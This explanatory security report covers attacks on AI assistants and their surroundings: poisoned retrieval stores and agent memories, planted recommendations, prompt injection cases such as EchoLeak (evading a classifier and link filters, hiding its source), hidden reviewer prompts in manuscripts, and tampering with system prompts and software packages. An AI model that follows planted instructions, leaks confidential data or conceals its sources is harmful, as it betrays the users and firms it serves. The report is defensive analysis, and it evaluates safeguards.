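Many commercial systems search in two steps. A fast search picks perhaps 100 candidate passages by comparing vectors. A reranker, a slower model that reads the question and a passage together, then chooses the few that go into the prompt. Developers add rerankers to get more relevant results, but rerankers also remove some planted passages.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, using small open models and 500 questions from each of three test sets. They trained the reranker only on harmless examples. On Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B, it cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 72.6% to 34.8%. It cut the success rate of one version of the later single-document attack, run here with five planted documents, from 85% to 27.2%.

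The researchers then adapted the attack to the reranker, and success went back up to 72.2% with five planted documents. With one, it was 58.6%. This version assumed the attacker could inspect the reranker, but a version without that access still reached 63% with five documents. A reranker is therefore useful mainly against attackers who haven't planned for one.

These systems were also inaccurate without an attack. The one with the reranker answered only 37.4% of the Natural Questions sample correctly. A model that often lacks the answer may be easier to mislead, so the exact percentages may not apply to a stronger system.

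### Medical images and reports

Some medical systems search for images as well as text. Given a chest X-ray, they find a similar one in their store and pass its report to the model as a guide. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, May 2026) tested how far poisoned pairs of images and reports could mislead the diagnosis.

Their attacker knows less than the one in most earlier studies. The attacker cannot see the doctors' queries, the model's inner workings or the search results, but has a sample of the store's contents. The team argues that an outsider could collect such a sample by using the system and keeping what it reveals. The attacker also needs a way to add entries to the store, though fewer than 1% of the entries were poisoned. The team kept the false text medically plausible because the models tended to correct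 or reject obvious errors.

Across five models and five public collections of X-rays and tissue images, performance fell by 8.78% on average, but the drop varied widely between tasks. On yes-or-no questions about one set of chest X-rays, GPT-5's score fell only from 93.9% to between 92% and 93.5%, depending on the search software. On MHIST, a set of images showing two kinds of bowel polyp, it fell from 69.2% to about 48.8%.

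The researchers adjusted these scores for guessing, so that 0% means chance and 100% means perfect. With two possible answers, a score of s means an ordinary accuracy of (1 + s) / 2. GPT-5's accuracy on the polyps therefore fell from about 85% to 74%.

Most queries did not retrieve a poisoned entry, but accuracy could fall sharply on those that did. On another set of tissue images, GPT-5 scored 92% with a clean store, but no better than chance on queries that retrieved a poisoned entry. The system gave the model only the best match, so when that match was poisoned, the model received no genuine entry. Systems that retrieve several entries may be less affected.

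A hospital might not notice the attack in its overall results. On that same set of tissue images, GPT-5 scored about 45% with no store to search and 69% to 77% with a poisoned one. The poisoned store helped on average, but the attack would still harm patients whose images matched a poisoned entry.

### Who can add or change a document?

Every experiment so far starts with the attacker's text already in the store. How hard it is to put text there depends on who writes to the store, and at a professional firm that list is longer than it may seem.

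Staff have the easiest access, and they can edit existing documents as well as add new ones. Editing may be worse, because a genuine memo with one altered figure keeps nearly all the wording that made it rank highly, so it already meets the retrieval condition. The study of construction regulations cites evidence that such small substitutions remain hard to detect, and research showing that attacks with equal success rates can have very unequal consequences. For example, changing a form's filing date and changing the load a beam must bear would each count as one success.

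Clients and opponents can get a false document into the firm's files without access to its computers, because the firm files what they send. Opponents also know what the firm will ask, an advantage that many experiments give the attacker. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 33 study attacks on known questions or records rather than unknown future ones. A stranger would struggle to guess the firm's questions, but the supplier's lawyers know that Calder & Rowe will ask whether the cap holds.

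Deliberate fraud by opposing lawyers is probably rare, since a letter that cites a made-up judgment identifies its sender. A more ordinary problem is that opponents' letters are one-sided by design. If the software cuts a letter into passages and loses the sender's name, the assistant may present the other side's argument as the firm's own research without anyone intending it. According to the construction study, researchers have not examined whether RAG systems attribute a value to the regulation that governs it, even when there is no attacker.

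The open web is the most exposed source, because anyone can publish a page for a search engine or crawler (a program that collects web pages) to find. Zou and colleagues cite a cautious estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A planted page would have a much better chance of ranking highly on a narrow point of law, where there may be only two or three good pages, than on a popular subject, where it has to outrank many.

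A closed library, such as a legal publisher's database of judgments, is much safer from outsiders because editors choose what goes in. An outsider would have to deceive them, recruit an insider or break in. Its contents can still be wrong, because an old judgment can stay in the database after a higher court has overruled it, and Korn's plain false passages show how easily a system can follow an outdated source.

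Calder & Rowe's own index lies between the two. The firm could lower its risk by searching the publisher's database for points of law and its client files only for facts, although a false fact about a contract could still do plenty of harm. There has been little research on controlling what enters a store. Of the 64 papers on attacks that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 deal mainly with poisoning the store before any search takes place, but only 4 of the 56 papers on defences deal mainly with that stage.

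It is uncertain how well the experiments predict attacks on a law firm. The text-based tests mostly used short factual questions with one accepted answer. Whether a court will enforce a liability cap depends on several facts and cases, so a single false passage might be less decisive. But it would be harder to notice, because there is no short correct answer to compare it with.

### False memories

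Agent memory is open to the same kind of attack, but the software writes many of the entries itself. At the end of a session it may save a summary, a list of facts or the full exchange, so a false claim the agent read in an email can end up in its notes. The agent may then use the claim in a later conversation that the attacker has no part in. David Kasabji of the IT company Conscia, interviewed in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), says that a planted fact "may be recalled and acted on weeks later".

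Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested this on simulated office assistants. In one example, an email says that a colleague has a new address. The assistant saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. The researchers tested five agent designs, each running on four models. After the agents had processed five days of ordinary office messages, the researchers sent them 16 such attacks by email or calendar invitation.

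The agents stored about 98% of the false content, and about 60% of the attacks later changed what an agent did. The least vulnerable design was affected in 28% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. It may have been less vulnerable because it treats memories as examples of past work instead of established facts. But it also obeyed an openly worded command more readily than the other designs did.

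Torres and colleagues distinguish outsiders from what they call internal adversaries, who include employees, contractors and suppliers. Both groups can only send messages, but internal adversaries know names, projects and who reports to whom, so their messages are more convincing. A false fact contains no command, so a filter for hidden instructions may let it through.

The 60% figure covers only a narrow case, in which the researchers followed each false memory with a request chosen to bring it up. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied a longer run of ordinary work. They planted one piece of text in the first session, then let the agent continue with office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The planted text was an instruction, but it could affect later sessions only through memory. The results below are for 93 runs with each of five memory systems, all using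 GPT-5.6-Luna.

| Memory system | Planted text stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |

Mem0 stored the planted text least often, possibly because it uses a model to extract facts from a session and drops some of the detail. Graphiti stored it almost every time, but its search often failed to retrieve it. Few Letta runs were affected, but those that were seem to have been affected repeatedly. Letta shows the agent some notes in every session, so a bad note can keep doing harm. Tailoring the planted text to each memory system raised the share of affected runs to between 30% and 71%.

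False memories can also multiply, because an agent that acts on one may repeat the falsehood when it saves a record of what it did. With A-MEM, about 40% of the later retrievals of poisoned text included an entry that the system had created or rewritten after the original. Deleting the first false memory might therefore leave others behind.

Planted text has less effect when an agent already remembers many harmless conversations. When the researchers gave the agents about 48 earlier conversations to remember before the attack, no system followed the planted text in more than 5.3% of later tasks, and Letta never followed it. But 45% of the runs with Memora still went wrong at least once, because some runs contained dozens of tasks and the agent could fail at any of them. A single misdirected email containing a settlement figure may be enough to harm a firm.

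*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving notes freely helps agents with long tasks but also makes them easier to poison, so limiting memory for security can make agents less useful. Checking notes before saving them helps against direct falsehoods, but *MemPoison* (2026) reports that these checks are much less effective against subtler attacks, such as those that stay inactive until a particular situation arises.

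### Companies that plant recommendations

The clearest evidence of attempts outside the laboratory comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites that open the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarise the page, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning.

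Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct requests of this kind. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. One of the businesses sold security products. Free software for adding such buttons to a website has made the technique easy to copy.

The figures count attempts, so they show that companies are trying this but not how often it works. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or whether anyone received worse advice. It says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. The researchers also looked only at links in email, so they would have missed buttons that people found while browsing.

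At Calder & Rowe, the associate might click such a button on the blog of an agency that supplies expert witnesses. Weeks later, the associate asks the assistant to suggest an expert on hospital software, and it names the agency first. The recommendation might be reasonable, which would make the influence harder to spot. Most assistants let users see and delete their saved memories, as Microsoft advises them to do, but the associate would have little reason to look.

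## How can an ordinary email or file take control of an AI assistant?

A false memo does harm when Calder & Rowe's assistant relies on it. An email or file can also contain instructions, and an assistant that follows them might search the client files and send what it finds to a stranger. In 2025, researchers showed that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used office assistant, leak confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw before any known attack, but in 2026 the same team found three new ways to get data out. Training has made some models much harder to trick, but nobody has found a complete fix. Limits on what an assistant can do still matter because they work even when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

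### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Websites had a similar problem long before LLMs. Many keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. If a site pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, the visitor can type SQL that the database will run as a command. Programmers can prevent this attack, known as SQL injection, with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database treats it only as data.

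Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he named it after this older attack, SQL injection. But the comparison can mislead. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) is by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which publishes its staff under partial names. He argues that the cure for SQL injection does not carry over to LLMs.

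A database handles commands and data differently, so programmers can enforce the separation. An LLM only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks an LLM to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve it. The recruiter's request and the hidden instruction reach the model in the same sequence of tokens, and either can affect the score.

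Developers can mark where outside text begins and ends, and providers can train a model to give that text less authority. Both measures make the model less likely to follow a hidden instruction, but it still can. Willison adds that a model may respond differently to the same text on different occasions, so a defence that works in one test may fail in the next.

Professional correspondence makes the problem harder because it is full of legitimate instructions. "Please send us the signed contract by Friday" is a normal sentence in a letter to Calder & Rowe. The assistant has to work out from context that the sender is asking the associate to do this, and that the associate has not yet agreed.

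### Three conditions for a leak

Willison identifies three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant: reading private data, taking in text that an attacker could have written, and sending information out. Calder & Rowe's assistant has all three, since it searches client files, reads opponents' letters and connects to the firm's email.

Removing the email connector would not necessarily stop data from leaking. A web address can include extra text after the name of the site, and whoever runs the site can record the whole address when a browser requests it. If the assistant writes a link with a settlement figure in the address, the figure leaks when the associate clicks. If the address is for an image, the figure can leak without a click, because browsers request images automatically.

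A single connector can also supply all three abilities. Willison describes one for GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code. The connector could read comments that anyone could post, open private code and publish proposed changes, so a hostile comment could lead an agent to publish the private code.

By June 2025, Willison had listed 17 cases of such leaks in commercial products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. The suppliers promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which the data had leaked. The models could still follow hidden instructions, but they could no longer send data by that route.

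### EchoLeak, stage by stage

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Outsiders cannot ask it questions, but they can email an employee who does. Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot operated. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is their own account.

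The attack began with an ordinary-looking email. Microsoft used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. The researchers worded their instructions as requests to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let the email through.

Nothing more happened until the employee asked Copilot a question. Copilot then searched for relevant passages, and the attack could continue only if the email was among them. An email about one subject would have matched few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one that covered many routine office topics. In their tests, Copilot retrieved it for questions on various subjects.

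The model's prompt now contained the attacker's text alongside the employee's private material. In the email, the attacker instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive information and put it into a web address in its answer. Ravia calls this an LLM scope violation, because text from an untrusted outsider directed the model to data the outsider had no right to see.

The attack had to bypass two more protections. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. The researchers used that form for an image, which the browser would request automatically. Microsoft also allowed images only from an approved list of websites, but a Microsoft Teams service on that list would fetch an outside address on request, and so it passed the secret to the researchers' server.

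Copilot normally names its sources, but the email contained an instruction not to mention the email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public records, notes that the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim does not have to open the email or click on anything. The victim did have to ask Copilot something that caused it to retrieve the email, but that is little protection for someone who uses Copilot all day. Ravia knew of no setting that an organisation's administrators could have used to prevent the attack.

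Anything in the model's context could leak, including earlier messages in the conversation and any documents or emails that Copilot had fetched. One answer would not have exposed a firm's whole archive, but Copilot fetches whatever is most relevant to the employee's question, so at a law firm the leak could well have included the most important material in a case.

Microsoft gave the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The scores measure how serious an attack could be, and Microsoft reported no known attack on a customer.

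Aim Security told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, before the public announcement on 11 June, and customers did not have to install anything. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft began removing embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content. It also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. Using these options makes Copilot less useful, because a client's email may contain the answer an employee needs.

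Reddy and Gujral also compared possible defences, without testing them. They expected strict limits on outgoing connections, or human approval, to stop the final leak, but did not expect labelling text from outside sources to be enough.

### Later leaks and the first criminal attempts

Researchers soon found other ways to extract data. One of them, ShadowLeak, affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and connected accounts to write reports. An email with invisible instructions could make Deep Research look for sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's website. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the request carrying the data came from the provider's computers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it on its own machines. The provider fixed the flaw in early August 2025.

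Varonis Threat Labs found a flaw called SearchLeak in Copilot's enterprise search. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes how one click on a genuine microsoft.com link could expose emails, calendar entries and files. Staff who checked where the link led would have seen nothing wrong.

On 3 December 2026, Simonovich described three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak* (2026). Simonovich works at Cato AI Labs, formerly Aim Security's research department. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the attacks sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft's documentation said that Copilot's sandbox, a closed-off area for running code, blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed.

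Microsoft fixed the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports the researchers' conclusion that "too little progress has been made". Cato has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells security products for AI systems, but three working attacks on the same product a year later are good evidence for it.

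Criminals have also begun to try prompt injection. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found deceptive emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. This is evidence of attempts, not of successful thefts.

### Hidden instructions in academic papers

Some professionals have used prompt injection to influence decisions about their own work. Academic journals and conferences ask other researchers to review a paper before accepting it, and some reviewers now give the paper to an LLM. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors were hiding instructions to LLMs in their manuscripts. A human reader would not notice the hidden text, but software that extracts the words from the file passes it to the model.

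*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 manuscripts containing hidden instructions to AI models on a public website for research papers. Some instructions told the model to write a positive review, while others gave it a detailed framework for its assessment. The true number of manuscripts was probably higher, because the search relied on particular phrases and authors could have removed the instructions before posting their papers.

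One defence of the practice was that the instructions were traps for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. The study rejects this because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. A trap could have asked the model to include a harmless, unusual word instead of praise.

*Nikkei Asia*'s discovery does not show whether any paper got a better review. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested the method on several commercial models, using 26 papers in its main experiments and varying the reviewer's request. It confirmed that hidden text could manipulate the models, but some attacks were not very effective. The effect in practice also depends on how many reviewers use an LLM and how closely they check its work.

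These attacks only required the model to read the author's text and produce an opinion that someone relied on. They did not need private data or a way to send information out, so Willison's three conditions explain theft but not every kind of harm. Suppose the supplier's lawyers disclose 4,000 documents, and Calder & Rowe's assistant sorts them by relevance. A hidden instruction in one email could make the assistant mark that email as irrelevant. The associate might then never read the email that would win the case, even though no information had left the firm.

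### Can better training solve the problem?

David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection can be. This argument is about current LLMs and does not rule out a future design with a real boundary between instructions and data. For now, David C advises organisations to treat the risk as permanent and to avoid using an LLM where they cannot accept the remaining risk. Microsoft likewise advises organisations to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it.

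In a more encouraging public test in 2026, Irarrázaval invited strangers to email an AI assistant called Fiu and try to obtain the contents of a secret file (*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, 2026). Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist prompt injection. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, some posing as administrators or describing an emergency, but none obtained the secret.

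Zero successes do not mean a zero success rate. If each email had an independent chance p of working, the chance that all 6,000 would fail is

(1 − p)^6000.

If p is 0.05%, or one in 2,000, this is about 5%. The result therefore suggests that the true rate for emails like these was below about one in 2,000. That is low, but an attacker can send many emails to many firms.

The test was also easier for the assistant than office work would be. Irarrázaval had told Fiu which specific file to protect, but a law firm cannot list every sensitive fact. Fiu also had instructions not to reply, so most attackers could not tell how close they had come. After about 500 emails, it wrote in its memory that the messages looked like a security exercise. Obvious attacks in a batch also made it more suspicious of the emails that followed, until Irarrázaval gave each email a fresh context.

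Such suspicion could make an assistant less useful if it spread to genuine messages. Fiu's instructions also barred it from running commands or changing its own files because of anything in an email. That is sensible for a public challenge, but many people want an assistant so that it can act on their email. The test did not measure how often Fiu would have mishandled legitimate requests. Model usage alone cost more than $500, or roughly eight cents an email.

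The memory experiments by Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues are less reassuring, since a planted instruction affected about a fifth of later tasks with the most vulnerable memory system. The two tests differ too much to rank the models, but the results suggest that an agent that resists instructions in strangers' emails may not resist those in text it retrieves from its own notes.

### What filters can and cannot catch

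A filter is meant to remove hostile text before the model reads it. Microsoft (2025) describes combining detection of hostile text with Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. In July 2026, Microsoft introduced an email filter for some business customers. It quarantines messages that it classifies with high confidence as containing an attack on an AI assistant (Microsoft, 2026).

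David C accepts that marking text can make attacks harder but is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase them. EchoLeak got past a classifier this way. Ravia adds that developers have too few good examples of real attacks to train classifiers well.

Willison is suspicious of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, calling that "very much a failing grade" in web security. If each of n hostile emails has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is

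1 − 0.95ⁿ.

This reaches 51% with 14 emails and 90% with 45. Copies of the same email would do worse than the formula suggests, because the filter would probably treat them alike. An attacker who learned from each failure could do better.

A stricter filter would stop more attacks but also more genuine emails. If Calder & Rowe received 10,000 emails a day and the filter wrongly quarantined 0.1% of the genuine ones, it would hold back about ten a day, one of which might contain a court deadline. Quarantining only the clearest cases would hold back fewer genuine emails but let more of the subtle attacks through.

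### Limiting what the assistant can do

David C recommends putting more effort into safeguards that do not depend on the model's judgement. The reasoning comes from an older security problem called the confused deputy, in which an attacker tricks a trusted program into using its powers on the attacker's behalf. David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" because developers can make it harder to trick but cannot remove the risk entirely. They should therefore limit what the LLM has the power to do.

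One simple rule is that an assistant's permissions should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. David C takes this rule from a discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista. The supplier's lawyers have no right to search Calder & Rowe's client files, so while the assistant has their letter in its prompt, ordinary software outside the model should refuse any request to search those files, however persuasive the letter is.

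The rule can take away much of what makes the assistant useful. The associate may want it to compare the letter with the hospitals' confidential records, which requires both in the same prompt. The firm could relax the rule for that task and block every way out instead. Each limit has a different price:

| Limit at Calder & Rowe | What a hidden instruction could still do | What the firm gives up |
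|---|---|---|
| No client files while outside text is in the prompt | Slant the summary of that text | Comparing a letter with the client's records |
| No outside text at all | Nothing by this route | Help with opponents' letters, experts' reports and most email |
| No outgoing messages, web requests, links or images | Slant the answer the associate reads | Sending email and consulting online sources |
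| Human approval before anything leaves | Slant the answer, or mislead a hurried approver | Time for each approval |

For confidential work, the best starting point is probably to block the routes by which the assistant could send data out, because it can still read everything the associate needs, and the associate can send any email personally. The block has to cover every route, and EchoLeak and ReLeak both used routes that Microsoft had tried to close. Human approval works only if the approver can see exactly what will be sent and where.

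Not every organisation can apply these limits properly. Willison notes that the published designs for safer assistants help developers, but not users who combine tools from different suppliers. An associate who adds a web connector to a restricted assistant may restore its ability to send data out.

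## How can the software, settings and connections around a model be tampered with?

An attacker can get around the limits on an assistant by breaking into the software that enforces them, without sending the model any text. In March 2026, a security startup reported that it had got into the database behind Lilli, McKinsey's internal assistant, and could have rewritten the instructions that Lilli follows. Nobody has reported that anyone rewrote them. But attackers have altered a software package, a coding assistant and an email connector that people use with AI. Standard software security controls would probably have stopped or exposed each of these attacks.

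### How CodeWall got into Lilli

McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023, and its consultants use it to search the firm's past research and analyse documents. CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, puts Lilli's use at more than 500,000 prompts a month in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, is its only employee, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*.

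On 28 February 2026, Price set an AI agent to attack Lilli without giving it a password or any inside knowledge. The agent found a public manual for Lilli's API, the set of addresses through which other programs send requests to Lilli. The manual listed more than 200 addresses, and 22 of them required no login.

One of the 22 wrote users' searches to the database. McKinsey's programmers had protected the text of each search against SQL injection, but the software pasted each request's field names, the labels that identify its parts, directly into its SQL. The agent recognised the flaw from the database's error messages, and after 15 more attempts it was reading live data. Price told The Stack that the break-in took two hours and $20 of model usage, and that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years.

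CodeWall reported that the agent could both read and write to the whole production database, the one that staff were using. It also listed what the agent had reached there and in connected systems:

| Part of Lilli | CodeWall's count | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million | Read discussions of strategy, mergers and client work |
| Files | 728,000 | Learn sensitive file names and perhaps download the files |
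| Passages of the index | 3.68 million | Read decades of McKinsey's research |
| Prompt and model configurations | 95 | See how McKinsey instructs Lilli, and rewrite the prompts |
| User accounts | 57,000 | Identify staff and see what they search for |
| AI assistants and workspaces | 384,000 and 94,000 | Work out how the firm organises its use of AI |
| Files and agent messages sent through outside AI services | 1.1 million and 217,000 | Follow documents from upload to retrieval |

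### What is established about the break-in

CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March and reports that McKinsey had secured all the open addresses by the next day. McKinsey confirmed the flaw and told The Stack that it had fixed the problem within hours. It also said its investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

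The two accounts seem to conflict, because CodeWall describes messages about client work. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up*, an outside commentary, explains how both could be true. CodeWall mostly describes what its agent could reach, while McKinsey describes what its investigators found had been accessed. A database can report that a table has 46.5 million rows without returning any of them, and CodeWall published no samples or screenshots that would show how many its agent retrieved. In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, D'Angelo, a co-founder of the AI-testing company Promptfoo, also finds the general course of the break-in credible but the exact counts unproven.

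The files are the most doubtful item on the list. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the firm stored them separately and that they were "never at risk". CodeWall may therefore have obtained only the file names, though these can reveal confidential information, such as which company a client plans to buy.

Both companies have an interest in their own version, since CodeWall was looking for customers when it published its account and McKinsey sells advice on AI. McKinsey's statement covers only client information. It leaves open whether the agent read messages about the firm's own business, and it doesn't mention the system prompts. CodeWall writes that an attacker "could have rewritten those prompts", but neither company reports any tampering with them.

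### Why it matters who can edit a prompt

How most software behaves depends mainly on its code. To change the code, a programmer writes a new version, colleagues review it and the company releases it. An intruder who can write to the database can falsify records, but usually can't change how the program works.

Lilli's database also held its system prompts, so one edit could have changed the advice every consultant received, without a new release for anyone to review. D'Angelo notes that the same applies to settings that control which documents an assistant retrieves and who may see them.

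Suppose an intruder adds a sentence to Calder & Rowe's system prompt that tells the assistant to treat liability caps as enforceable when in doubt. Every lawyer who asks about caps would get a slanted answer, possibly with genuine citations. The system prompt is part of every request, whereas a planted memo affects an answer only when a search retrieves it. Training a model to resist prompt injection probably wouldn't help, because it teaches the model to give the system prompt more authority than outside text.

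CodeWall argues that such a change would leave no trace in the logs. According to the outside commentary, this claim is too absolute because some organisations record every change to a database. Whether anyone would notice the change depends on what the organisation records and whether someone checks those records.

Editing a chatbot's prompt can quickly change how it behaves, as happened with Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to an xAI co-founder, the employee had not asked anyone for approval. Users found the instruction because xAI let them read Grok's prompts.

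Three months later, Grok began bringing up theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and admitted that someone had got round its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported.

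These are xAI's explanations of its own failures. They don't involve an outside break-in, but they show that one person can change a public chatbot's answers by editing its prompt. Users noticed both changes because one was in a prompt they could read and the other produced bizarre answers. A slight bias on liability caps, in a prompt that only the technology team sees, could go unnoticed for much longer.

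### Controlling changes to prompts

Requiring a login on all 22 addresses would have closed the route that CodeWall describes. But McKinsey's tests had missed the problem for two years, so a firm also needs protection that still works when a login check is missing.

One such protection is to store prompts apart from everyday data, where the software that handles users' requests can read them but not change them. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the search page could still steal the prompts but could not alter them through that page. Another is a version history that records who made each change, when, and who approved it. The firm should keep this record where an intruder in the main database cannot edit it.

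The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers much of this. Although voluntary, it separates requirements from recommendations. It requires version control for the parts of an AI system, but only recommends logging changes to system prompts and being able to restore a version known to be good. The code was intended as the basis for an international standard, and ETSI, a European standards body, published one in January 2026 (ETSI, 2026).

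These controls would be easy for Calder & Rowe to run because its system prompt is perhaps a few pages long. A simple program could compare the live prompt with the approved one every few minutes and alert the technology team to any difference. Checking the index is much harder because staff add documents to it all day.

A version history also helps after an attack. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) advises organisations to ask after a breach whether anyone altered the model's behaviour and whether they need to recheck past answers. If Calder & Rowe can see from the history that the false sentence was in the prompt from Monday to Thursday, it can review four days of advice instead of a year's.

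### Compromised software packages

AI systems also contain a lot of code that their owners didn't write. A package is a bundle of code that programmers can download and reuse, and installing one often installs several others it depends on. LiteLLM is a free package that lets a program use models from many providers. People and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the main public collection of packages for the programming language Python.

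On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran on its own code. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and they appear to have used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

The altered versions searched a computer for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, then sent them to a web address that looked as if it belonged to LiteLLM. Software that connects to many AI providers is a good place to look for keys because it needs one for each. One version ran whenever Python started, even if the program being run did not use LiteLLM. It also tried to spread to other servers in the same group.

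PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked the two versions. LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI runs the store and is the better source for this. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, there would have been some 258,000 installs in that time. The share that fetched an altered version was therefore about

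119,000 / 258,000 ≈ 46%.

PyPI itself estimates 40% to 50%. These users had not specified a version, so their software took the newest one. The number of organisations affected must be much smaller than 119,000, because automated systems may download the same package many times a day.

FutureSearch, an AI research company, noticed the malware when a bug the attackers had left in one version made it start endless copies of itself, which crashed a computer. According to the company's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), nobody there had deliberately installed that version. A connector in a programmer's code editor had installed it automatically as a dependency.

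Some companies suffered more, including Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. Mercor confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). It described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026).

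The simplest protection is to pin packages, which means setting the software to install one exact version of each. PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists each version with a digital fingerprint of its contents. LiteLLM reports that customers who used its official ready-made installation were safe because that installation pinned its packages. But pinning doesn't show that a version is harmless, so a firm that pins an infected version will keep installing it for as long as the store offers it.

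PyPI also suggests a cooldown, a setting that blocks any package published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have been many times longer than this attack. Cooldowns also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises combining them with a scan for known flaws. Some update tools exempt security fixes from the delay.

Signed releases would also have helped. The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process and uploaded their versions directly to PyPI. PyPI offers projects a signed record of how each release was made, along with publishing credentials that expire quickly, so stolen ones are soon of little use. If LiteLLM had already used this system, the altered versions would have lacked the usual record, but only users whose software checked for it would have been protected. LiteLLM has since adopted the system.

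### Altered assistants and connectors

An attacker got malicious code into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, so checking the release's signature would not have exposed the attack. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an access key in Amazon's build system had broader permissions than it needed. The attacker used the key to add the code to the assistant's public repository, where its source code is stored, and Amazon's release process automatically included the malicious code in version 1.84.0.

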